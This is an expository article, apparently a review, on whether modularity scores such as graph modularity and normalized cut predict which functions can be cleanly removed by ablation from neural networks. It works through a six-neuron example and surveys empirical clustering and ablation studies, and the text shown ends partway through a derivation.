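# Do modularity scores predict which functions can be removed from a neural network?

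## What module scores and ablation tests measure

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into parts that work separately. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a fixed rule to the total and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the whole network does well at some task, and in most networks nobody assigns a job to any particular neuron. Researchers have nonetheless looked for modules inside trained networks, meaning groups of neurons, weights or directions of activity that they can treat as units. A network with modules would be easier to inspect and change.

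*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of modularity. A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within groups of neurons and sparse between them, and functionally modular if each group does something distinct. A structural score measures the wiring, and researchers compute it from the weights, or from similarities between neurons, without testing any function. They usually test function by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, or replacing its activity, and recording what the network can no longer do.

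Structural scores based on weights are attractive because they need no data or list of tasks. Ablation needs both, as well as a candidate group of neurons to switch off. There are far too many groups to try them all, since a single layer of 256 neurons has more than 10^77 possible subsets. Researchers therefore often cluster a network by its connections and treat the clusters as candidates for separate functions. But structural scores don't measure function directly, so whether a high score predicts a clean ablation is an empirical question.

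The answer matters to anyone who wants to remove one capability from a model and keep the rest. For example, a developer might want a language model that cannot write malicious software but still writes ordinary software well. The developer can delete a module if modules exist and structural scores find them, but deletion will damage other abilities if the parts that look separate in fact serve many tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, raise this concern about methods that edit particular weight matrices to change what a language model states as fact, because other behaviours may depend on the same matrices. Here, a function is removable if it disappears when its module is deleted, the other functions remain intact, and it does not return after a little further training.

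### From a network to a graph

Every score discussed below starts by turning the network into a graph, a set of nodes with weighted edges between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, make each neuron a node, including the inputs and outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers get an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, a node is a channel (the output of one filter), and the edge weight is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of filter that links two channels. The graph leaves out biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its total, and the signs of the weights, so a connection that excites a neuron counts the same as one that suppresses it.

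In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) add an alternative that uses activity instead of weights. They run the network on a set of inputs, record each neuron's activity on each input, and set the edge between two neurons to the square of their Spearman correlation. The Spearman correlation compares ranks rather than raw values, so it is high whenever one neuron's activity rises steadily with the other's, even if the relationship isn't linear. These edges can join neurons in any two layers, and they depend on which inputs the researcher picked. Squaring again removes the sign, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions get as strong an edge as two that always move together.

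A network of six neurons is enough to show all the measurements at work. It has inputs x1 and x2, hidden neurons h1 and h2, and outputs y1 and y2. The hidden neurons use the ReLU rule, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals alone. Five connections have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0:

- x1 to h1, x2 to h1, and h1 to y1
- x2 to h2, and h2 to y2

For nonnegative inputs, the network performs two tasks, computing y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x2. The proposed modules are {x1, h1, y1} and {x2, h2, y2}, and one connection, from x2 to h1, crosses between them.

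### Graph modularity and the normalized cut

The best-known structural score is graph modularity, or Q. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced it for networks of people, web pages and the like. Q is the share of connection weight that falls inside modules, minus the share one would expect there by chance given each node's total connections. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, extends the score to weighted graphs. Summed module by module, it is

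$$Q = \sum_{s}\left[\frac{w_s}{m} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where m is the total edge weight in the graph, w_s is the weight of the edges inside module s, and d_s is the sum of the degrees of that module's nodes. A node's degree is the total weight of the edges attached to it. The first term is the share of weight inside the module, and the second is the share expected there by chance.

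The six-neuron network has five edges (m = 5), and four of them lie inside modules, a share of 4/5. The degrees in each module add up to 5 out of a total of 10, so random wiring would put (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 of the weight inside modules. Q is therefore 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.30.

Whether a Q of 0.30 is high depends on the comparison. Newman's rule of thumb is that values of about 0.3 or more usually indicate a good division, and Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure typically fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Béna and Goodman note that Q can reach at most 1 − 1/g for g groups of equal size, which is 0.5 for two groups. According to *Quality functions in community detection* (2007), the best Q found in a network is meaningful only if it clearly exceeds the best Q of a random graph of the same size, because chance fluctuations alone can make the random graph's best Q very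 high.

Most of the work on trained neural networks that Filan and colleagues began uses a different score, the normalized cut or n-cut. It adds up, over all modules, the connection weight leaving the module divided by the module's total connection weight:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here W(X_i, X̄_i) is the weight of the edges between module X_i and the rest of the network, and vol(X_i) is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes. A low n-cut indicates a clean split, as a high Q does. In the six-neuron network, one edge of weight 1 leaves each module and the degrees in each module sum to 5, so n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40.

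Each term in the sum is the probability that a random step from a node in the module leaves the module, where the node is chosen with probability proportional to its degree and the edge with probability proportional to its weight. Here that probability is one in five. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) derives this interpretation and explains why the n-cut divides by module size. Minimizing only the weight of the severed edges would often split off a single node. In the example, splitting off y1 alone severs one edge, as the proposed split does, but its n-cut is 1/1 + 1/9, or about 1.11.

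N-cut sums one term per module, so its value can be at most the number of modules, and two values are comparable only when that number is the same. Filan and colleagues use twelve modules for their main results, and their untrained networks with four hidden layers score between 10.2 and 10.4. A low n-cut can also be misleading. Some of their networks had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues judged that the score did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained those networks.

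### Finding the modules

In the example somebody proposed the modules. In a real network an algorithm has to find them, and checking every possible split for the lowest n-cut is computationally out of reach for large graphs. Spectral clustering is the standard shortcut. It replaces the search over splits with a problem in linear algebra:

1. Build the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A holds the edge weights, D holds the degrees on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix.
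2. Compute the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, k being the number of modules wanted. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales.
3. Describe each neuron by its k entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Group neurons with similar entries, using the ordinary clustering method k-means.

The method works because eigenvectors with small eigenvalues have similar values at strongly connected nodes. In a connected graph, the first eigenvector is constant, so it carries no information. For the six-neuron network, the second eigenvector, up to scale, has the values 1, 0.76 and 1 for x1, h1 and y1, and −0.25, −1.15 and −1.50 for x2, h2 and y2. Splitting the neurons by sign recovers the proposed modules, and no other split of this network into two has a lower n-cut or a higher Q.

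The shortcut comes with no guarantee of quality on larger graphs, as von Luxburg stresses. She describes ladder-shaped graphs on which one version of it cuts more and more edges as the ladder grows, although cutting two would be enough. The researcher also has to choose k, the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues chose 12, while Hod and colleagues chose 16 for their smaller networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

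A clustering algorithm returns clusters even if the network has none worth finding. Filan and colleagues therefore report two results for each network. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself. Relative clusterability compares it with the n-cuts of copies of the network, 50 in most experiments, whose weights they randomly shuffled within each layer. The copies have the same weights in a different arrangement, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than the copies, its score is due to the arrangement. If it does not, its score may be due to a few very large weights. The shuffle controls for the distribution of weights but does not test function.

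Activation-correlation clustering groups neurons whose activity rises and falls together across inputs. Hod and colleagues do this by running the same spectral algorithm on the correlation graph. The choice of graph can change the scores considerably. Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Then x2, h2 and y2 always have equal activity, so the edges between them have weight 1. But h1 and y1 also partly follow x2, so each has an edge of weight 0.5 to every neuron in the other module. Switching from the weight graph to the correlation graph lowers Q from 0.30 to 0.12 and raises n-cut from 0.40 to 0.76 for the same network and the same two modules. Rescaling the weights can also change the scores, even when every output stays the same.

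### Switching part of a network off

Ablation is modelled on lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers learn what a brain region does by studying the effects of damage to it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the two methods as the same kind of inference, in which a part presumably helps produce a behaviour if damaging that part impairs the behaviour. The experiment is much easier in artificial networks because researchers can damage any set of neurons, measure the result, and restore the network exactly.

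A researcher who ablates a neuron must choose a value to replace its activity, because the neurons downstream still need an input from it. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activity over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its activity on another input, drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its activity on a matched input that differs only in the respect under study.

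In the six-neuron network these give different measurements of the same neuron. With the inputs as above, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs, with an average of 1. Take the damage to be the average squared change in y1:

- Zero ablation gives 1.5.
- Resample ablation gives 1.0.
- Mean ablation gives 0.5.
- Counterfactual ablation, with x1 drawn afresh and x2 held fixed, also gives 0.5.

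Zero and mean ablation give different results because zero ablation removes both a component's average and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). For h1, removing the variation accounts for 0.5 and removing the average accounts for the other 1.0. That 1.0 has little to do with what h1 contributes on any given input, and zero is an arbitrary reference point according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). Resample ablation does worse than mean ablation because it averages the effects of many different insertions, some of them badly wrong for the input, while mean ablation inserts one average activity (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

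Mean and counterfactual ablation both score 0.5, but they affect y1 differently. After mean ablation, y1 is always 1. After counterfactual ablation, y1 still depends on x2 but no longer on x1. Counterfactual ablation is therefore better for testing whether h1 handles x1 in particular. It is less suited to testing what the network can do without h1, because the replacement value still carries information about the input.

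Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the replacement value matters so much. Ablation can hurt a network through deletion, which removes information that later neurons needed, or through what they call spoofing, in which the inserted value gives later neurons wrong information. Spoofing can make the input look like a different one or produce a combination of activities that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures the part's importance. To isolate it, they choose the constant that does the least damage, reasoning that any additional loss under another constant must come from spoofing.

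They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model correctly completes with "John". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage that the common methods measured was therefore spoofing, and a zero-ablation figure alone is weak evidence of how much a task depends on a part. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that are often left implicit: the replacement value, the performance metric and the set of inputs that supplies the reference activity.

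### Reading the damage

One ablation and one task cannot show that a module is separate from anything. For that a researcher needs a damage matrix, a table of performance losses with one row per ablated module and one column per task. Here is the matrix for zero ablation of the hidden neurons in the example:

| Ablated | Loss on y1 | Loss on y2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ablating h1 destroys only y1, and ablating h2 destroys only y2. Using another replacement value can change the diagonal entries (mean ablation of h2 gives 0.25 instead of 0.5), but the off-diagonal entries stay zero because h1 has no connection to y2 and h2 has none to y1.

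Ablation specificity summarizes a row by how much larger the loss on the module's own task is than the losses on the other tasks. The difference is 1.5 for h1 and 0.5 for h2 because y1 takes larger values, not because h1 is more specialized. Béna and Goodman avoid this problem by rescaling. Their networks have two modules and two subtasks, each of which is to recognize one of two handwritten digits. They score how strongly each module bears on each digit, from 0 (no link) to 1. For each module, they subtract one digit's score from the other's to get a number between −1 and 1, and then they take half the distance between the two modules' numbers. The result is 1 only when each module matters for just one digit and that digit is different for the two modules.

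Hod and colleagues apply the same idea to image classifiers, treating each image class as a task. They ablate a cluster, record the drop in accuracy for each class, and subtract the smallest drop from the largest. They then compare the cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The control is important because removing any neurons tends to hurt a network.

Li and Subramani define specificity differently. They study circuits, small sets of a model's components that cause a particular behaviour. For a given task, they take the accuracy lost when they ablate its own circuit and subtract the average accuracy lost on that task when they ablate the circuits of other tasks. This compares entries in a column of the damage matrix instead of a row. Suppose ablating module 1 lowers accuracy by 50 points on both task A and task B, while ablating module 2 lowers it by 50 points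 on B only. In the column for task A, module 1 looks highly specific, with a gap of 50 points. The gap in its row is zero because ablating it damages both tasks equally. A developer who deletes module 1 to get rid of task A also loses task B, so the row is the relevant comparison for removing capabilities.

If ablating module 1 harms task A and spares task B, task A may just be more fragile, so that any damage of that size would affect it first. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which ablating module 2 also has the opposite effect, harming B and sparing A. The six-neuron network has one. Neuroscientists have argued that double dissociations can mislead too, but a double dissociation does rule out the explanation that one task is merely more fragile.

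All of these tests check whether a module is necessary, meaning that the task fails without it. A module is sufficient if the task succeeds with everything else switched off. To measure necessity, Li and Subramani ablate the circuit and, as a control, a random set of components of the same number and type. They subtract the accuracy left after ablating the circuit from the accuracy left after ablating the random set, then divide by the intact model's accuracy.

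Even in this six-neuron network, a module can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. The first module is necessary for y1, but with only {x1, h1, y1} running, y1 equals x1 instead of x1 + x2 and is wrong whenever x2 is 1. The module depends on the connection from x2, which crosses the module boundary. The second module is sufficient for its task, since y2 is exactly right with only {x2, h2, y2} running. The connection from x2 to the first module also breaks the double dissociation if one ablates whole modules and not just their hidden neurons, because setting x2 to zero along with h2 and y2 worsens performance on y1 by 0.5. The conclusion about this network therefore depends on whether the second module includes its input, which a developer planning a deletion would have to settle before looking at any score.

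## The case that connection patterns reveal function

A neuron affects the rest of its network only through its connections. If two groups of neurons have no connections between them and lead to different outputs, ablating one group cannot change the other's output on any input. So when the n-cut is zero and each task has its outputs in its own module, ablating a module can affect only that module's task. The case for structural scores is that this guarantee should weaken gradually as connections appear between the modules, so a fairly clean split should still indicate fairly separate functions.

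Clustering by weights requires no data or list of tasks, and it keeps the number of groups to ablate manageable. Sixteen clusters in a network with four hidden layers give at most 64 groups of hidden neurons, one for each combination of cluster and layer.

The most defensible version of the view is that clusters are better candidates for ablation than random groups of neurons. Hod and colleagues present their methods as a way to screen for such candidates. A bolder version is that a good modularity score predicts that ablating a cluster will remove one function and spare the others. The evidence for the first version is much better.

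### Trained networks against their shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues tested whether training produces clean splits, starting with small fully connected networks that recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Five networks given ordinary training on digits had an average n-cut of 10.02, against 10.17 for copies with shuffled weights, and each of the five scored lower than all 50 of its copies. The gap was larger, 8.35 against 9.25, when they trained the networks with dropout, which turns off random neurons at each training step, and then pruned them by deleting small weights until only a tenth remained.

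Other kinds of training gave different results. Pruned digit networks trained with L1 regularization, which penalizes the total size of the weights, had an average n-cut of 10.06, far worse than the 2.72 of their shuffled copies. Most of the small convolutional networks were no easier to split than their shuffled copies. The same was true of most mid-sized ones trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, except when Filan and colleagues used both dropout and pruning. But all six large ImageNet networks they took from other researchers were easier to split than at least 98% of their shuffled copies.

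Even where the difference is reliable, it is small. VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, has an n-cut of 7.80, compared with an average of 8.21 for its copies. Dividing by the 12 modules gives the average probability that a random step leaves its module, which is 0.65 in the trained network and 0.68 in the copies. Most of the connection weight therefore crosses module boundaries, and these networks are far from the extreme at which selectivity is guaranteed. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of this work, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

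Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images made of two digits side by side. In one version the digits differed and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully read each half separately before combining them. In the other version both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the networks that added digits had an average n-cut 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for the networks that named one digit, which fits the hypothesis. With clothing images, however, the gaps were similar, at 0.41 and 0.35.

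In a related experiment, Filan and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of digit images and images of vertical lines that it had to count. They expected the network to devote different regions to each kind of image and so to have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either kind alone. Instead, its n-cut was 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits. They caution that the line images are artificial, so the result may not generalize.

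Two further results show how a network can get a good score without separate functions:

- **Memorization.** Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels learned nothing, and their n-cuts matched those of their shuffled copies. When Filan and colleagues cut the set to 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorized all the labels, and all ten then scored lower than every one of their copies. The score therefore tracks learning, but this dataset has no subtasks for modules to perform.
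- **Starting weights.** Filan and colleagues assigned hidden neurons to ten random groups before training and strengthened the connections within each group. After training and pruning, digit networks that started this way had an average n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost the same accuracy. The groups were arbitrary, so much of the improvement reflects where training started.

### Ablating the clusters

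*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports an early ablation test of clusters identified from a network's weights. The researchers divided a network trained to recognize clothing into ten clusters and switched off the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer. They called a part important if it contained at least 5% of that layer's neurons and if switching it off reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. The reduction also had to be larger than for each of 100 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Some parts met all three criteria, but many others were too small or had a statistically detectable but slight effect on accuracy.

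They also ablated important parts in pairs. If one part stopped mattering once another was gone, they inferred that information flowed from one to the other. Parts of the same cluster seemed to pass information to each other, as expected if clusters were working units. But the experiment measured only overall accuracy, and they warn that it gives "almost no understanding of the specific function" of the modules.

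Hod and colleagues turned this into a systematic test, which works as follows:

1. Build a graph from the network's weights or from its activity correlations, and cluster either the whole network at once or one layer at a time together with its neighbours. This gives four clusterings of each network.
2. Split each cluster by layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. Each piece is a group to be tested.
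3. Set every weight into or out of the group to zero, and record the drop in accuracy overall and for each image class.
4. Do the same to 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
5. Rank the real group's damage against that of the random groups.

Without the match for size and layer, a cluster might look important only because it is large or sits in a sensitive layer.

Hod and colleagues combine the ranks with a number they call the Fisher statistic:

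$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here n is the number of groups and p_i is the percentile of group i, which is low when the group does more damage than the random ones. A real group compared with 19 random ones can take any of 20 ranks, so the percentiles run from 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05. If clustering were no better than chance, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the statistic would average 0.98. Higher values mean that unusually many groups rank near the top. The logarithm gives top ranks far more influence than bottom ones. A group that does more damage than all 19 random groups contributes 3.69 to the sum, while one that does less damage than all of them contributes 0.03.

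The effect measure uses the size of the damage instead of its rank. For each group it is 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from ablating the real group and μ is the average damage from ablating the random ones. It is 0 if the real group does no damage, 1 if it does as much as the average random group, and close to 2 if it does vastly more. Hod and colleagues average it over all groups. A value of 1.05 means roughly 10% more damage than the random average.

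An average effect measure below 1 can come from groups that do uneven amounts of damage as well as from groups that do less damage than random ones, so it is best read alongside the Fisher statistic. For example, if one real group does twice the random damage and another does none, together they do as much damage as two random groups, but their effect measures are 1.33 and 0, which average 0.67.

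### Important groups that are not specific

The test gives two results for each network. One uses the drop in overall accuracy, which measures how important a group is. The other uses the class range (the gap between the most and least damaged image classes), which is closer to ablation specificity.

For VGG-16 on ImageNet, with weight-based clustering of the whole network, removing the groups did more damage than removing random groups, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes. The overall drop has a Fisher statistic of 2.54, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) percentile of 0.08, where chance gives 0.38. Its effect measure is 1.205, which corresponds to about 1.5 times the damage from random groups. The class range has a Fisher statistic of 0.49 and an effect measure of 0.790.

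A cluster can matter more to a network than a random group of neurons without being specialized for any class. Suppose ablating a cluster lowers accuracy by 10 points on every class, while ablating a random group lowers it by 0 to 15 points depending on the class, and by 6 on average. The cluster is more important, but the difference between its most and least affected classes is 0 points, compared with 15 for the random group. Deleting the cluster would not help a developer who wanted the network to stop recognizing only one class.

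Hod and colleagues applied four clusterings to each of five networks, 20 cases in all. The Fisher statistic for the overall drop was significantly above chance in 19 of them. For the class range it was significant in only two, and the effect measure was below 1 in all 20.

Both exceptions are weight-based clusterings of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. With the whole network clustered at once, its class range has a Fisher statistic of 2.12, far above chance, but an effect measure of only 0.407. This can happen when the groups are uneven. For example, ten groups would give a Fisher statistic of 1.86 and an effect measure of 0.55 if five had class ranges 20% above the random average and higher than all 19 of their random counterparts, while the other five had class ranges of zero. Clustering found some groups that were unusually class-specific, but the typical group was less class-specific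 than a random one.

Hod and colleagues count this as a positive result, which is reasonable for screening, where a researcher can keep the groups that stand out and ignore the rest. The finding held with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16, but it depended on how they trained the network. Without dropout and weight penalties, the Fisher statistic for the class range fell from 2.12 to 1.13, while the effect measure rose from 0.407 to 0.995.

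A large class range is also a weak form of specificity. A group whose removal causes a 60-point drop on one class and a 30-point drop on all the others has the same range as a group whose removal causes a 30-point drop on one class and none elsewhere. Only the second group could be deleted without harming performance on the other classes.

Comparing the ablation results with the n-cuts that Filan and colleagues measured gives a rough check on whether the score predicts anything about ablation. The table covers weight-based clustering of whole networks and lists the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure. The two papers used the same ImageNet networks. Their three smaller networks had similar designs and training methods but were trained separately, and the papers used different numbers of clusters for every network.

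| Network | N-cut: trained / shuffled | Overall drop | Class range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 / 10.17 | 2.13, 1.123 | 0.91, 0.701 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.69 / 10.67 | 1.29, 0.837 | 0.84, 0.527 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.36 / 8.25 | 1.50, 0.682 | 2.12, 0.407 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 / 8.21 | 2.54, 1.205 | 0.49, 0.790 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.90 / 8.51 | 1.42, 0.926 | 1.13, 0.957 |

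The two networks with the most important groups, the fully connected one and VGG-16, were both easier to split than their shuffled copies. ResNet-18 was too, but its groups were no more important than those of the CIFAR-10 network, which was no easier to split than its copies. The class range shows no sign of the predicted relationship, since the network with the highest Fisher statistic was no easier to split than its copies and the one with the lowest clearly was. Five networks are too few to settle whether a better n-cut goes with more specific damage, but these five give no support to that claim.

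### Could the groups serve something other than classes?

Hod and colleagues reply that the groups may do coherent jobs that don't correspond to image classes. Their clearest example uses the same kind of image as Filan and colleagues' addition test, two digits side by side with their sum modulo 10 as the label. When they clustered the first layer of networks trained on this task and visualized which pixels each cluster responded to, almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image. Reading the left digit is a real subtask, but every label depends on both digits, so ablating the neurons that do it should damage all ten classes about equally, and the class range would not reveal the module.

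They also made a more general measurement, using optimization to construct the image that most excites each group's neurons and comparing the total excitation with that of random groups. If one image can strongly excite the whole group, its neurons probably respond to related features. In VGG-16, weight-based groups reached a Fisher statistic of 1.72 and an effect measure of 1.043, which corresponds to about 9% more excitation than random groups. In the CIFAR-10 network, groups based on activity correlations reached about twice the random level, but this is less surprising because the clustering had already picked neurons whose activity varied together. The small convolutional networks showed no significant effect.

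The reply is plausible, and it weakens the conclusion that the groups have no specialized function. But it does not show that deleting a group would remove one function and leave the rest, because exciting a group of neurons is a different experiment from ablating it. Testing that requires a list of features the groups might serve, and clustering by weights was appealing mainly because it needed no such list. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead chooses neurons by their contribution to named tasks, then ablates them.

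Redundancy could also explain the importance results. If several neurons do nearly the same thing, clustering will tend to group them, and ablating that group will hurt performance more than ablating a random one, which leaves some of the duplicates in place. The cluster would then be important without being a module in any interesting sense. Hod and colleagues offer two arguments against this. Clustering by activity should pick out duplicates more readily than clustering by weights, yet its groups were not reliably more important. Dropout also encourages redundancy, yet several measures of importance and coherence were higher in CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or weight penalties. These arguments make it unlikely that redundancy explains all of the results, but it may still contribute.

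Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between clustering by weights and clustering by activity, which is some of the best evidence for using weights. One would expect activity-based clustering to find better groups, because it can draw on how the network behaves on real inputs. In VGG-16, the weight-based groups had the higher Fisher statistics for importance, at 2.54 and 2.15 against 1.89 and 1.66. A researcher without data therefore seems to lose little by screening with weights alone.

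In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) combine the two lines of work and conclude that image classifiers up to ImageNet scale are often highly clusterable and locally specialized. Their ablations support local specialization in that some clusters matter more than random groups of neurons, but give much less support to the idea that each cluster performs its own subtask that could be removed.

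### Recovering subtasks that are known in advance

Image classifiers are a hard test because nobody knows what subtasks they contain. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) instead trained small networks on Boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to other such strings, and designed the subtasks themselves. In one function, two outputs depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and the other two depend only on inputs 3 and 4. In another, many outputs reuse the result of a single intermediate calculation.

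Ordinary training did not always make this structure visible. Patil and colleagues measured how strongly an input was linked to an output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and adding up the products. In the function with separate inputs, inputs 1 and 2 should have strong links to their own outputs and weak links to the others. Every network computed the function perfectly, but only those with one hidden layer had this pattern. A weight-based score could therefore miss subtasks that a network performs correctly.

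Patil and colleagues pruned the network to make its structure visible. They first removed whole neurons, starting with those whose removal should change the network's error least, and retrained after each round. They stopped when the network could no longer match its original accuracy, then removed individual connections in the same way, starting with the smallest weights. Pruning neurons first matters because pruning connections alone revealed separate inputs but often missed a densely connected calculation that several outputs reused. Finally, they grouped neurons in each layer by which later neurons they could reach, and merged strongly connected groups across layers.

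The method usually recovered the known subtasks when the network had more layers than the function needed. In 33 of 36 trials with networks that classified two MNIST digits at once, it found two completely separate modules. It did less well on a harder task, computing three Boolean functions of two digits. The three output modules usually appeared, but the middle layers often merged into one module. Success also fell when two subtasks shared more of their inputs. This is a serious limitation for tasks such as naming a digit and judging whether it is odd, which both need the whole image.

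Patil and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the modules matched the known structure of the task, but they did not measure the specificity of ablating a module. When two modules have no connections between them, ablating one must be selective for the reason given at the start of this section, so the 33 successful digit trials are good evidence that pruning can produce removable parts. But the procedure retrains the network on data many times, so it shows that a network can be reorganized into modules that reflect its subtasks, not that the weights of an existing model already reveal such modules.

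### Training for modules and then disabling them

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did intervene on their modules. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train agents to move around small grids and reach a goal, avoid obstacles or find the correct one of two keys. To encourage modules, they assigned each neuron a position in space and penalized longer connections more heavily. During training they also swapped neurons' positions when that shortened important connections. They then pruned the networks and trained them further without the penalty. The resulting networks had visibly separate parts, one for each axis of movement.

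The Louvain algorithm detects modules automatically by searching for the split with the highest graph modularity, Q, but on these networks it often cut a module into pieces. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to the chance term in Q, which assumes that any two nodes could be connected, whereas neurons in a layered network connect only to adjacent layers. They therefore merged neighbouring modules when this improved a combined score. Half of that score is isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. The other half is agreement with clusters based on activity correlations, so the method needs data as well as weights.

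To find out what each module did, Soligo and colleagues set all its parameters to −50 to disable it, then recorded the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. In one network for the key task, disabling one module cut up and down moves from 51% of actions to 2%, and disabling the other cut left and right moves from 49% to 3%. In a network for a three-dimensional grid, disabling each of the three modules reduced moves along a different axis by 72% to 85%.

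This looks like a double dissociation, and it is the closest any of these studies comes to a specificity test, but it has three weaknesses. Soligo and colleagues measured shares of actions, which always add up to 100%, so fewer moves along one axis automatically raise the share along the others. The modules also include the output neurons that choose the actions, and a large negative value there could suppress those actions whatever the rest of the module does. Finally, the study did not compare the modules with random groups of the same size and layer, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on having found the right modules.

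Success rates in the same key network are harder to interpret. The agent reached the right key in 94% of episodes before the intervention, and in 35% or 39% after the loss of one module. Most routes require both kinds of movement, so a drop is expected, and overall success cannot show whether the remaining module still works. Soligo and colleagues offer indirect evidence that it does, because the proportion of actions that ended in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. A more direct test would measure the change in each task's output separately. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) does this for networks trained on several tasks, zeroing one weight at a time.

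One comparison supports the idea that more isolated modules can be ablated more cleanly. Soligo and colleagues repeated the intervention on a key network trained with a much weaker penalty on long connections, which on average produces less isolated modules. Disabling one module still cut its own moves by about 90%, but disabling the other cut its moves by only about 40%. Under the strong penalty, the cut was more than 90% for both modules. The bolder version of the view predicts this relationship, but the evidence comes from two networks with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, both trained to be modular. Inducing modules also lowered the agents' average success. At the point where modules first emerged, it was about 12% lower in the two obstacle tasks and less than 1% lower in the key task.

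## The case that high structural scores can come without separate functions

Modules could lose their independence after only a few connections appear between them, because a few connections can carry a lot of information. A network could then score close to the maximum while its modules did overlapping work. The case for structural scores assumes that modules instead lose their independence gradually as connections appear.

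Béna and Goodman tested this most directly. They built two modules into each network, chose how many connections ran between them, trained the networks, and measured what each module had learned to do. Building in the modules avoided a problem with clustering trained networks. If ablating the clusters has unspecific effects, a researcher cannot tell whether the network had no modules or the algorithm missed them.

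### A task that needs one shared bit

In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons, all connected to one another. The connections are recurrent, so a neuron's activity at one time step feeds into its module at the next. The network runs for two to five steps. Each module sees its own image of a handwritten digit and has its own outputs. A fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exists, with the same number in each direction.

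The network has to name one of the two digits, and which one depends on their parity (whether each is odd or even). If D₁ and D₂ are the digits, the answer is

$$T = D_1\,\sigma + D_2\,(1-\sigma), \qquad \sigma = (D_1 + D_2) \bmod 2$$

If the images show 0 and 3, the sum is odd, so σ is 1 and the answer is 0. If they show 4 and 2, the sum is even, so σ is 0 and the answer is 2. The paper's worked example picks the other digit in each case, but the task is equally hard either way. Béna and Goodman also train the network on the opposite rule, which asks for the other digit, so it has to report both digits.

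The task has an obvious modular solution in which each module needs only one bit from the other. If the images are 0 and 3, the first module recognizes the 0 and signals "even", and the second recognizes the 3 and signals "odd". Each module then has enough information to determine which digit goes where. Béna and Goodman call the setting "seemingly ideal for the emergence of specialization", so a failure to specialize here is informative.

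### How Q saturates

Because Béna and Goodman set the connections themselves, they can compute graph modularity exactly. Each module of n neurons has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run in each direction between the modules. The total is 2n² + 2pn², of which 2n² lie inside modules, a share of 1/(1 + p). The two modules are the same size, so random wiring would put half of the connections inside them. Subtracting gives

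$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

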